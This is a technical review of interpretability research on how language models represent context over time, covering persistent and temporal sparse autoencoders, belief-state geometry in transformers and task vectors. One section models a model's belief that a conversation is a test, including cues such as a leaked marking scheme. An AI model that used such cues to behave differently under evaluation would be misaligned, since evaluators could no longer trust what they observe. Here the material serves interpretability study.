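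In natural documents, $R$ fell roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$. In documents spliced together from unrelated sentences, it fell roughly as $\tau^{-0.9}$. By these fits, $R$ at 100 tokens is about 23% of its one-token value in natural text and under 2% in spliced text. This measure subtracts the mean over all documents, so it keeps the steady part that subtracting each document's own mean would remove. It also keeps the effect of repeated wording, which splicing removes, so the gap could arise because the model remembers a topic or because it reads about the topic again.

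Knowing a feature's past activation also helped reconstruct later activations, but only slightly. With a standard SAE, this removed 0.89% of the remaining error one token later in Pythia 160M and 0.40% in Gemma 2 2B. After 16 tokens, the reduction in Gemma was about 0.02%.

### What Persistent SAEs learned

The learned decay rates were heavily skewed towards fast features. In Pythia 160M the median $\lambda$ was about 0.13, and only 5% of features exceeded about 0.45. Varying the starting values, or the length of training sequences from 32 to 512 tokens, made little difference. Larger models had slower features, with a median of 0.34 in Pythia 12B.

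These memories are short. A $\lambda$ of 0.45 has a time constant of just over one token. The paper's examples from the slowest 1% of Gemma's features have values from 0.77 to 0.92, or time constants of about 4 to 12 tokens. "Slow" in this study often means lasting for a phrase or a sentence, and a feature has to be activated repeatedly to stay high for longer.

The running state had little effect on reconstruction quality. In Gemma, the Persistent SAE explained 73% of the variance, the same as an ordinary SAE. However, its decoder could use about 560 non-zero entries per token. With only the largest 20, it explained 69%, compared with 72% for the ordinary SAE. Interpretability scores measured how well a language model could predict where a feature would activate, using an explanation the model had written. The fastest half of the features scored 0.89, the slowest 1% scored 0.79, and an ordinary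 SAE scored 0.87. Slow features responded to broad topics such as cosmology and ethnic conflict, while fast features responded to specific strings, such as the words "all of".

Slow features activated disproportionately at punctuation and conjunctions, and fast features at nouns. Der and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the activation at a full stop summarises the sentence before it. A model that stored its conclusions at such positions and retrieved them when needed could produce this pattern, so the pattern fits retrieval at least as well as it fits a state that is continuously present.

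For the main test, the researchers joined segments of exam questions from five subjects, including astronomy and business ethics, and trained a linear probe to predict the current subject at each token. They scored the probe by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. In Gemma, a probe on the slowest 1% of features reached 0.80, compared with 0.56 for a random 1% and 0.83 for all features. The slowest features did nearly as well as features the researchers had picked using the subject labels. Ranking features by $\lambda$ is therefore a simple way to find the ones that track a subject.

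### Averaging over whole passages

Der and colleagues leave the SAE alone and change its input. They average the activations over a turn $T$, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, and train on the average:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\bar{x} - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(\bar{x}))\|^2$$

Averaging over a turn mostly cancels out details that vary from word to word and keeps what the tokens share. In one example, an assistant said that 95 is the highest number below 100 with no 9 in it. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature for incorrect answers to puzzles of this kind, while the ordinary SAE had features for digits and arithmetic but none for the mistake. Across 2,000 turns from chats with Qwen2.5 7B, a judge model rated the turn-averaged features the more complete description in 88% of their comparisons on average. The ordinary SAE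 was better at picking out the right turn from ten candidates (95% against 74%), because rare words identify a text more precisely than its general character does.

An average over a turn can't show how a signal is distributed across the tokens. A signal with a strength of 10 at one token in a hundred and zero elsewhere has the same average as one with a strength of 0.1 at every token. If a turn-averaged feature indicates that the user works in medicine, the model might represent her profession at every token or only at a single full stop.

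Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, average over passages of 32 to 512 tokens in Qwen3.5 9B. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs a passage's own average. Their Cross-Chunk SAE takes the average of one passage, $\mu_A$, and predicts that of its neighbour in the same document, $\mu_B$, and the reverse:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B\|^2 + \|\hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A\|^2\right)$$

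A passage's exact wording is little help in predicting the next passage, but its subject is. A third version, Joint-Chunk, combines both tasks.

In random samples of features, 34.8% from Mean-Chunk represented a stable concept rather than a surface pattern, compared with 17.2% from an ordinary SAE. After the researchers removed cues such as "wait", Mean-Chunk detected 66% of passages in which someone revises a plan, while ordinary and Temporal SAEs detected under 5%. Cross-Chunk was best at matching passages from the same document that shared few words. It ranked the matching passage in the top five of 749 candidates 77% of the time, compared with 64% for Temporal SAEs.

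The Qwen model read the two passages with no attention between them, so it could not carry information from one to the other. Yet of the five kinds of SAE that Wang and colleagues compared, the Cross-Chunk SAE had the most persistent features. Persistence here means how much more often a feature was active in both passages than it would be in two unrelated passages. Features can evidently look persistent just because the two passages share a subject.

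### Where the results conflict

The Persistent SAE researchers trained their own Temporal SAEs for comparison and found that $R(\tau)$ didn't clearly separate the high-level group from the rest. Like Bhalla and colleagues, they scored smoothness by the largest jump a feature makes between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's activations, so lower scores are smoother. For Gemma, both teams got 0.10 for the high-level group and 0.15 for the rest. For Pythia, Bhalla and colleagues got 0.09 and 0.17, but the retrained version scored 0.18 and 0.11, so its high-level group was less smooth than the rest. The contrastive loss seems not to have had its intended effect in that run, which may explain part of the disagreement between the teams.

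That can't explain the Gemma result, where the high-level features were smoother but not clearly more persistent. The loss acts only on adjacent tokens, so a feature that rises and falls gently over ten tokens would keep the loss low without lasting a hundred.

Wang and colleagues found stable concepts in about 17% of features for both Temporal and ordinary SAEs. This could still be consistent with the semantic gains that Bhalla and colleagues report, because Wang and colleagues sampled from the whole dictionary and the contrastive loss shapes only a fifth of it. If the share of stable concepts had doubled in that fifth and stayed the same elsewhere, the total would have risen by only three or four percentage points. Temporal SAEs also scored better on retrieval, which suggests that the loss has some effect.

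Results for Temporal Feature Analysis also differ. Lubana and colleagues found that it explained 79% of the variance on web text, the same as the best ordinary SAE. In the Persistent SAE comparison, it explained 62% in Gemma, against 73% for an ordinary SAE. Lubana and colleagues trained on a billion tokens, while the Persistent SAE team trained on about 500 million. Lubana and colleagues describe training runs in which the novel part dominates early and the predictable part takes over later, so the shorter run might have ended before this shift. Temporal Feature Analysis also adds about a billion parameters in its attention layer, whereas a Persistent SAE adds one number per feature.

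A more basic disagreement is whether high-level features should be smooth at all. Der and colleagues decided against rewarding smoothness because conceptual features in an ordinary SAE often activate at scattered positions. The model may represent such concepts only intermittently, as retrieval on demand predicts. Alternatively, the underlying signal may be steady, and the SAE's limit on active features may make it appear to flicker. Lubana and colleagues prove a related result, that an SAE with too low a limit must switch between different sets of features even for nearly identical activations. Scattered activations are therefore weak evidence against the model representing a concept continuously. Projecting the raw activations onto the feature's direction, as $R(\tau)$ does, avoids this problem.

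### The autoencoder's memory and the model's

The autoencoder computes the running state of a Persistent SAE, and the language model doesn't use it. If $a_t$ were noise, independent at every token, $h_t$ would still have a lag-one correlation of $\lambda$. A large $\lambda$ would therefore make even noise look slow, so a slow code doesn't show that the model holds a slow state. The same objection applies to Temporal Feature Analysis, whose attention layer can read all earlier activations, and to any SAE that averages over a passage.

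The Persistent SAE paper acknowledges that its slow features are smooth partly by construction, and it measures how much of the effect disappears without the running state. In Gemma, the slowest features scored 0.034 for smoothness (lower is smoother) with the running state $h_t$ and 0.263 with the new activations $a_t$. An ordinary SAE scored 0.14, so the slow features' new activations are less smooth than usual. The paper also joins four sentences on different subjects and compares the codes of every pair of tokens. Tokens from the same sentence were more similar than tokens from different sentences by 0.57 with $h_t$ and by 0.03 with $a_t$. The paper concludes that the activations record local information and the state accumulates it into context. If so, most of the tracking in this example comes from the autoencoder's averaging.

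They also tried adding a running average to an ordinary SAE after training.

| Code for Gemma 2 2B | Variance explained | Subject AUC, 1% of features | Subject AUC, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random features | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Averaged afterwards with λ = 0.9, random features | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Averaged afterwards with λ = 0.99, random features | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
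| Averaged afterwards with learned λ, slowest features | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE, random features | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest features | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The table supports the researchers' main point that only the Persistent SAE both reconstructs the activations well and concentrates the subject in a few features. But an ordinary SAE with every feature averaged at $\lambda = 0.9$ carried the most information about the subject, scoring 0.91. Random samples of its features also beat random samples from the Persistent SAE. Averaging ordinary features over roughly the last ten tokens is therefore enough to identify the current subject, so success at this task needs no slow state in the model.

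There is better evidence that some of the persistence comes from the model. When the researchers grouped a Persistent SAE's features by $\lambda$, groups with a higher $\lambda$ also had a higher $R(\tau)$. $R(\tau)$ uses the model's own activations at the later token, so the autoencoder's memory can't inflate it. The activations therefore do stay aligned with these groups' directions for longer, although repeated wording could be the reason. The researchers also suggest that renewed activation, as well as the decaying state, helped slow features signal a prompt injection hundreds of tokens after it ended.

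The objection does not apply to Temporal SAEs, because once trained they encode each token alone. On the same four sentences, their high-level features had a similarity gap of 0.14, while ordinary SAEs showed almost none. That is much less than 0.57, but all of it came from information present at individual tokens. When Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question, some features kept firing in later, unrelated texts. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model may retain the earlier context. A carried state is a natural explanation, since nothing obvious in the new text would make these features fire and the encoder had no memory. However, the evidence comes from a single plot.

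Running a Temporal SAE on the paired nurse and florist transcripts would be a stricter test. If a high-level feature differed throughout the cake recipe, neither the wording nor the autoencoder could explain the difference.

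## What an ideal predictor would have to track

The searches described so far start from a model's activations and try to work out what they represent. We can also calculate what an ideal predictor would need to know about the text so far, then look for that in the activations. When the text comes from a simple, known process, we can calculate this exactly. The predictor needs the belief state introduced earlier, a distribution over the text's hidden causes. Small transformers do represent this belief state, but it can change sharply at a single word even when the hidden cause stays the same.

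### Hidden Markov models and the Bayesian update

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a process that is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that emits 01R01R and so on, where each R is randomly 0 or 1. Its three hidden states are the three positions in this cycle.

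Suppose an observer knows the rules but not the current place in the cycle, and the first token is a 1. It could be the fixed 1 or a random token that happened to be a 1, which is half as likely, so the observer should give these explanations probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If the next token is also a 1, the first must have been the fixed 1 and the second the random token, and the observer knows the exact place in the cycle from then on.

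To write this as a general rule, let $\eta$ be a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state. Let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a process in state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. After token $x$, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The numerator weighs each state by how well it explains the token and allows for the move to the next state. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. This procedure is known as Bayesian filtering. Each update needs only the previous belief and the new token, just like the state of a recurrent network.

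The next-token probabilities follow from the belief, but they can contain less information. In the 01R process, an observer who has seen "01" knows that the next token is random, while one who has seen "10" is evenly split between two places in the cycle. Both should give even odds for the next token. But if that token is a 0, the one after it must be a 0 in the "01" case and a 1 in the "10" case. A predictor that kept only its next-token probabilities could not tell the two cases apart, so it could not reliably predict that later token.

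For a recurrent network, this argument amounts to a theorem. Shai and colleagues note that the implication is much less obvious for transformers, which can attend to earlier tokens, so they had to test whether a transformer represents the belief state.

### The fractal in the residual stream

The main experiment in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* used Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. Each state favours a different token. According to an earlier post with the same title, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.90 at each step and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05, so a state lasts ten tokens on average. After each transition, the process emits the new state's favoured token with probability 0.85.

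If an ideal predictor starts with equal probabilities, one A token raises its belief in state A to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.97. If a B token follows the first A instead, the belief falls to 0.36. A single token can therefore change the belief a lot, even though the hidden state usually hasn't changed.

A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token's update maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside it, and the next update does the same to that copy. The beliefs an observer can reach therefore form a fractal, which is a far more specific prediction than most probing experiments test.

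Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next token of Mess3. They then recorded its activations for all possible input sequences, at every position, and used ordinary linear regression to predict the correct belief $b$ from the activation $a$:

$$b \approx W a + c$$

The fitted points from the final layer reproduced the fractal closely.

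A regression with 64 inputs might produce a spurious pattern, so the researchers ran several controls. When they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, the fractal remained and the error was similar. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, as the model's predictions improved, so it doesn't come from the architecture alone.

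In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so this experiment can't show which of the two the model represents. Shai and colleagues therefore trained another transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if they differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. The distances between beliefs in the model's activations matched the distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-token probabilities.

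The regression recovered these 36 states only from all the layers together. A model can drop a distinction before its last layer if it doesn't affect the next token, so a probe on one layer could miss a belief that the model represents. The 2024 experiments changed no activations, so they didn't test whether the models use the belief.

### How attention approximates the update

The exact update is sequential, but a transformer has only a limited number of layers in which to compute it. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined transformers with a single layer trained on Mess3. They found that attention treats each earlier token as a separate piece of evidence and adds up the corrections:

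$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any evidence, $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$, and each bracket is the change in belief that token $z_s$ would justify by itself. The weight on a token $n$ places back shrinks as $(1-3x)^n$, where $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other states. The influence of past hidden states on the current one decays at the same rate. A feed-forward network then adjusts the sum towards the true belief.

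If $x$ is 0.15 and a state emits its own token with probability 0.6, the sum gives 0.75 after two As in a row, close to the 0.73 given by Bayes' rule. With the settings of the 2024 post, the sum is 1.29, which can't be a probability, and the correct belief is 0.97. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the formula fits attention's output well when the own-token probability is between 0.2 and 0.6, and less well outside that range. They also predicted that one attention head would fail when $x$ exceeds 1/3, because the correct weights then alternate between positive and negative, which a single head can't produce. A one-head model did worse, and adding a second head fixed the problem.

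A probe can read the belief at every position in these models, as continuous presence predicts. But the models compute it afresh at each position from the earlier tokens, as recomputation predicts, because a single attention layer can't access beliefs computed at earlier positions. They need the belief at every position because every next token in Mess3 depends on the hidden state. A probe that succeeds throughout a context therefore doesn't show that the model carries anything from one position to the next.

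Deeper transformers can apply the update almost exactly. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, gave a nine-layer model a different five-state HMM in every sequence, with its rules encoded at the start. Over 20 steps, the model's predictions differed from the exact Bayesian ones by an average of 0.0001 nats. The paper distinguishes accumulating evidence about a fixed fact from carrying forward a belief about a changing state, which corresponds to the earlier distinction between held values and updated variables.

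### Test or ordinary use

Suppose a conversation has two possible hidden causes, "test" and "ordinary use". The cause stays the same throughout, so an ideal predictor only has to accumulate evidence about it. This is easiest to calculate with odds, the probability of a test divided by the probability of ordinary use. Each cue multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the cue is in a test than in ordinary use. This assumes that each cue adds independent evidence.

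An observer starts with a probability of 0.10 that the conversation is a test. A strong cue, such as part of a marking scheme left in the prompt, might be 50 times as likely to appear in a test as in a non-test conversation. A weak cue, such as a slightly too tidy question, might be 1.2 times as likely.

| Evidence so far | Odds of a test | Belief in a test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| One cue with a ratio of 50 | 5.56 | 0.85 |
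| Ten cues with a ratio of 1.2 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Twenty-two cues with a ratio of 1.2 | 6.13 | 0.86 |
| One cue with a ratio of 50, then one that is 50 times likelier in ordinary use | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The strong cue immediately adds 0.75 to the belief that the conversation is a test, while each of the ten weak cues adds only 0.02 to 0.04. A later cue can undo the jump just as suddenly, even though whether the conversation is a test doesn't change.

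Slow feature analysis could still find the belief if it jumped only once. A reading that jumps halfway through 1,000 tokens and is otherwise constant has a lag-one correlation of 0.998. But if strong cues in both directions keep arriving, so that the belief has a one in five chance of switching between two extremes at each token, the lag-one correlation is 0.6 and the time constant is about two tokens. So even a belief about an unchanging fact can change quickly, and a direction doesn't have to be slow to track one. Being slow isn't enough either, since the slow directions in Gemma mostly tracked things like legal boilerplate and page templates.

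Checking whether a signal responds to evidence in the right proportion would be more informative. The strong cue adds 3.9 to the log odds and each weak cue adds 0.18, so a reading that tracks the log odds should move about 21 times as far for the strong cue. A reading that only follows the vocabulary of tests need not keep this ratio. A perfect predictor would need this belief only if tests and ordinary conversations continue differently at some point.

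### Known processes in large pretrained models

Large models weren't trained on Mess3, but they can learn an unfamiliar process from examples in the context. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models (up to 9 billion parameters) sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 HMMs. The models' predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. On the last 5,000 letters, linear probes recovered the belief state with a best-layer $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and the process. In two of the four families of HMMs, the activations predicted the belief state better than the true next-token probabilities did.

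Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief at the last ten positions with a different one. The model's predictions shifted to match the new belief, but inserting a random belief did not have this effect. Edits in the final third of the layers worked best. When they steered the belief in roughly the first third, later layers tended to restore the original predictions, perhaps by recomputing the belief from the letters. The shift could come only from the part of the belief that determines the next-token prediction, so the experiments don't establish whether the rest affects later predictions.

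Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, reached the less favourable conclusion that models approximate the answer from short windows of recent tokens and don't carry out the optimal step-by-step inference. They compared 12 models with standard prediction methods on 75 HMMs, then patched activations in Qwen3 1.7B. The most effective patches came from a method that learns how much weight to give each token in such a window. They also found cases where a probe could read the belief but the model didn't appear to use it there. For a process that changes slowly, even replacing the whole activation at the last position in the first three layers had little effect on the prediction. The later layers could still read the original tokens at the other positions.

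These findings are largely compatible. In Balcells and colleagues' comparison, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model typically predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last three to five letters, though for some processes it matched a method that uses as many as eleven. When a process forgets its past quickly, a short window gives nearly the same answer as the full belief. In the slower process that Dai and colleagues studied, a token's influence shrinks by about 10% per step, so about 1% is left after 44 steps. Evidence about whether a conversation is a test doesn't fade like this, so a model that used only short windows would lose it.

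The rules of each HMM are also a hidden cause, and they stay fixed for the whole sequence. Since predictions kept improving for thousands of letters, the models must have used evidence from much earlier in the sequence. They may have looked up what followed similar letters before, which is closer to retrieval than to maintaining a belief across the sequence.

There is also evidence that pretrained models add up evidence on a logarithmic scale. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example answers in the voice of an unusual character. They then measured the probability that its next answer would fit. Their formula for the log odds of a fitting answer is

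$$\log o = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a m$$

where $b$ is the starting log odds, $N$ is the number of examples, $m$ is the strength of steering, and the other letters are fitted constants. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour in data held out from the fit. Probability is an S-shaped function of the log odds, so the model's behaviour barely changed at first and then changed quickly, although each example was of the same kind.

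Because the exponent is below 1, repeated cues count for less than they would for an ideal observer. If $\alpha$ were 0.3, for example, the ten weak cues above would count as five, and the belief in a test would reach only 0.22. But the formula describes average behaviour and doesn't show where the belief is represented in the activations or whether the model keeps it between answers.

### Ordinary text, where the causes are unknown

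Shai and colleagues point out that an HMM with infinitely many hidden states can describe any collection of text, so the theory covers ordinary language in principle. They suggest treating each user as a separate part of the process. A conversation never crosses from one user to another, so the model has to infer both who the user is and the conversation's current state. But nobody can list the hidden states of a real conversation or calculate the correct belief, so the regression has no target. A full belief would also need more dimensions than the residual stream has.

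Models could save much of this space by tracking causes separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on five independent three-state processes whose outputs were merged into a single token. A joint belief over all combinations needs 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need 10. The models' activations came to occupy about 10 dimensions, with the five beliefs in orthogonal subspaces. When the causes weren't quite independent, the models still tended to represent them separately early in training, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate. If large models do the same, a belief about being tested could occupy a few directions of its own, separate from beliefs about the user or the task.

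*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) studied text closer to ordinary language, with a known hidden cause. Gemma 2 2B wrote 400,000 short documents while being steered along one of eight SAE directions arranged in a ring. Each direction stayed active for 20 tokens on average before switching to a neighbour. A new 110-million-parameter transformer, trained only on this text, represented the correct belief about which direction was active with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A probe identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the rules and the steered model's word probabilities. The belief is therefore much harder to recover than in a toy language, even when the cause affects every token.

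Most of this performance didn't depend on knowing how the cause changes. A second model, trained on text where the direction jumped to any of the other seven, still scored 0.41 on the ring text, and the two models were indistinguishable on tokens before the first change. In the two main dimensions of the activations, the average for each direction fell on a neat ring. Jerpelea warns that activations may retain traces of the previous direction for a few tokens, which would pull the averages for neighbouring directions together. When Jerpelea counted only tokens before the first change, the ring disappeared from those two dimensions, but a more targeted analysis still found it.

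The evidence is thinner without a planted cause. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma 2 9B for groups of SAE features that form triangles or similar shapes, as beliefs over a few causes would. Because features can form such a shape without encoding a mixture of probabilities, Levinson tested whether the position within the shape predicts the next token better than the best single feature in the group. Five of 13 candidates passed, and none of three random groups did. Only one of the five also responded to steering better than the random groups, and it seemed to represent whether the text was in the first, second or third person. Most of the other candidates concerned grammar or register, which nearby words usually reveal.

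Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, used the model's own answers as the target instead. After each sentence of a story, they asked the model to rate qualities such as how happy or sad the story was. The ratings rose and fell with the plot, and linear probes on activations from the story alone predicted them well. This shows that the activations contain the information needed to produce the ratings, but it doesn't show that an ideal reader would give the same ratings. A straight direction may also be too simple a description, since *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that beliefs about numerical sequences often lie on curved surfaces.

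These results give the strongest support for the general claim that large models represent hidden causes when doing so helps predict the text. They give weaker support for exact Bayesian updating, which researchers have checked only where they knew the process that generated the text. Chat models are also trained further to give preferred answers, and we can't tell from a theory of optimal prediction which beliefs survive that training. Researchers can't calculate how strongly a model should believe "this is a test" in a real conversation, but they can add cues of different strengths and check whether stronger cues shift the measured belief more.

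## The task: identity is always readable, the working representation is not

The task a model is doing is a hidden cause that often stays fixed for a whole prompt but matters much more for some tokens than for others. For example, a prompt might list pairs of opposites, such as "hot: cold, fast: slow", and end with "true:". The task largely determines the word after the last colon, but it is little help in predicting which word will start the next pair. In experiments on prompts like this, a probe could identify the task at almost every token, but the activations that could make the model perform the task appeared only just before an answer.

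### Task vectors and function vectors

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A few-shot prompt contains a handful of examples, and a zero-shot prompt contains none.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, showed that one activation can often replace all the examples in a prompt. They gave a model several examples of a task, followed by a dummy query such as "Plum →", and saved the activation at the last arrow after layer $L$. They then ran the model on a different query alone, such as "Corn →", and overwrote the activation at its arrow with the saved one. The second prompt contains no examples, so any information about the task they demonstrated must come from the copied activation, which they call a task vector. This vector can't simply contain the answer to the second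 query, because it was computed from a different query.

If $S$ is the set of examples and $x$ is the real query, the claim is that

$$T([S, x]) \approx f(x;\, \theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

where $T$ is the model's ordinary output, $\mathcal{A}$ is the work of the first $L$ layers, which compress the examples into the task vector $\theta$, and $f$ is the work of the remaining layers, which apply $\theta$ to the query. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, this procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the models had with examples. Without the patch, accuracy was 10 to 20%. Layers near the middle worked best.

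The vector can also override examples that are still in the prompt. When the examples showed the last item in a list being chosen, but Hendel and colleagues inserted a vector for choosing the first, the model gave the first item in 78% of cases.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from attention heads, the separate units within each layer that look up earlier tokens. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for a task, then inserted the average into prompts whose example answers they had shuffled. The heads that most increased the probability of the right answer formed a set $A$, and the function vector for task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs:

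$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in A} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Here $\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$. In GPT-J, the set had only 10 heads. Adding the function vector to the last token of a zero-shot prompt raised accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8% to 84%. These heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, which suggests the model collects information about the task from those positions when it needs to answer.

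Both methods take the vector from the last token before the answer. Every account predicts that the model represents the task there, so neither result shows whether the model also represents it at any other token.

### Two tests at every token

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for representations of the task throughout the prompt. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, then repeated the experiments on three Qwen3 models. Their 14 simple tasks included giving antonyms, naming capitals, picking the middle word of five and counting the colours in a list of three words. Every prompt put each question after "Q:" and each answer on a new line after "A:".

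The decoding test used a linear probe, trained at each layer and position, to identify which of the 14 tasks the prompt contained. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time. The transfer test copied the activation at a format token, such as "Q" or the new line, onto the same token in a zero-shot prompt and measured how often the model then gave the right answer. This test used a separate search for the best layer for each kind of token, so it could find a working representation even at a different depth from the one at the last colon.

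Suppose the few-shot prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "fast" with "slow", then asks the dummy question "early". The zero-shot prompt asks only about "true". The table shows the typical pattern of results.

| Token in the few-shot prompt | Task the probe identifies there | Effect of copying the token's activation |
|---|---|---|
| "Q" at the very start | None, because no example has appeared yet | None |
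| "Q" before "early" | Antonyms | Answer usually still wrong |
| Colon after that "Q" | Antonyms | Answer usually still wrong |
| New line after "early" | Antonyms | Answer usually still wrong |
| Last "A" | Antonyms | Answer usually still wrong |
| Colon after the last "A" | Antonyms | Model answers "false" |

Later text can't change the activations at earlier tokens, so each answer colon in the middle of a long prompt has the same activation as it would if the prompt ended there. Once the prompt contains a complete example, the working representation therefore appears at each answer colon but not at the format tokens of the questions in between, while the task's identity stays readable throughout.

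A few tasks, such as naming the company that makes a product, showed some transfer from other tokens. Li and colleagues think this is probably because the answer sometimes starts with the same token as the question. Function vectors gave the same overall pattern in Qwen3, with strong transfer only from the last colon. In Gemma 3, function vectors didn't restore the tasks at all, so they can't confirm the pattern there.

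Differences in wording could explain part of the probe's success, since a prompt about capitals is full of country names. To check this, Li and colleagues tested nine list tasks that draw on the same vocabulary, and accuracy stayed high. These tasks still differ in length, because some ask for one word out of five and others ask the model to rearrange three. A probe given only the word counts of the questions and answers could score 56% on the nine tasks, compared with 11% for guessing. But the word counts are the same whether the task is to pick the first word of five or the last, so a probe that scores well above 56% must be using something about the relation between question and answer.

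These prompts also contain nothing unrelated to the task, like a conversation in which the nurse mentions her work in every message. The label at "Q" could therefore come from the example that ended one token earlier. To test whether the model carries the label, researchers would need to put a long unrelated passage, like the nurse's cake recipe, before the question.

### How evidence accumulates

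Li and colleagues extracted task vectors after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples. In 12 of the 14 tasks, vectors extracted after more examples restored more accuracy, roughly in proportion to the model's improvement on the full prompt. The activation at a single colon can therefore summarise evidence from many examples. In Gemma, the vectors for a task tended to become more alike with more examples, but in some Qwen3 models they became more varied.

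This vector is missing from the tokens between answer colons, so the model can't be refining it by passing it from each token to the next. At the final colon, the model could instead read the vectors at earlier answer colons, or gather the evidence again from the examples. The transfer test can't distinguish these possibilities.

The accumulation fits the picture of belief updating in small transformers. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained models on sequences such as rolls of a biased die, where the "task" is which of several known dice produced the rolls. They found that the activation at position $t$ is approximately

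$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\, \theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average activation at that position, $\theta_k$ is the task vector for die $k$, and $\nu_{s_t}$ encodes the current token. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ add up to 1 and closely follow the Bayesian probability of each die. If the rolls so far make one die 70% likely and another 30% likely, the activation contains the two task vectors in about those proportions.

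Every roll depends on the die, so these models need the mixture at every position. In the question-and-answer prompts, the model needs the rule mainly when it is about to answer. This difference may explain why the working representation is continuous in the first setting and intermittent in the second, but nobody has varied how often the model needs the information within a single experiment.

Larger models also show a stronger task signal as examples accumulate. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found attention heads whose outputs, translated into words, name the task, with words such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. In Llama 3.1 8B, prompts with instructions and prompts with examples shared 73% of these heads on average. Prompts with more examples activated more of the heads, and activated them more strongly.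 In 14 of 17 tasks, the number of active heads or the strength of their output rose with accuracy. Amplifying the heads' outputs corrected some of the model's wrong answers, so the signal affects behaviour.

Two counting tasks were exceptions to the pattern in Li and colleagues' experiments. The model had to count either the colours or the fruits in a list of three words, so the answer to "snake, gold, indigo" is "two" when counting colours. All three Gemma models improved substantially with more examples, but task vectors taken after 32 examples restored less than half of the accuracy the models had with those examples in the prompt. The counting tasks also failed to transfer in Qwen3, as did translating from English to French and picking the first word of five.

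Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track an intermediate state, and that the model either doesn't compress this process into one activation or can't restart it from one. This is plausible because a count has to be updated. But having to examine a list isn't enough to prevent transfer. Gemma also has to examine the list to give the position of the only colour or fruit in a list of three, and those tasks weren't among its failures.

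### Answers with several parts

Some prompts required several tasks in one answer. For instance, the correct answer to "upper, Greece, artists" was "lower, Athens, artistes", which combines an antonym, a capital and a French translation. A task vector from the colon before the answer usually restored only the antonym. One vector supported the whole answer in some cases where a single rule governed it, such as rearranging a list.

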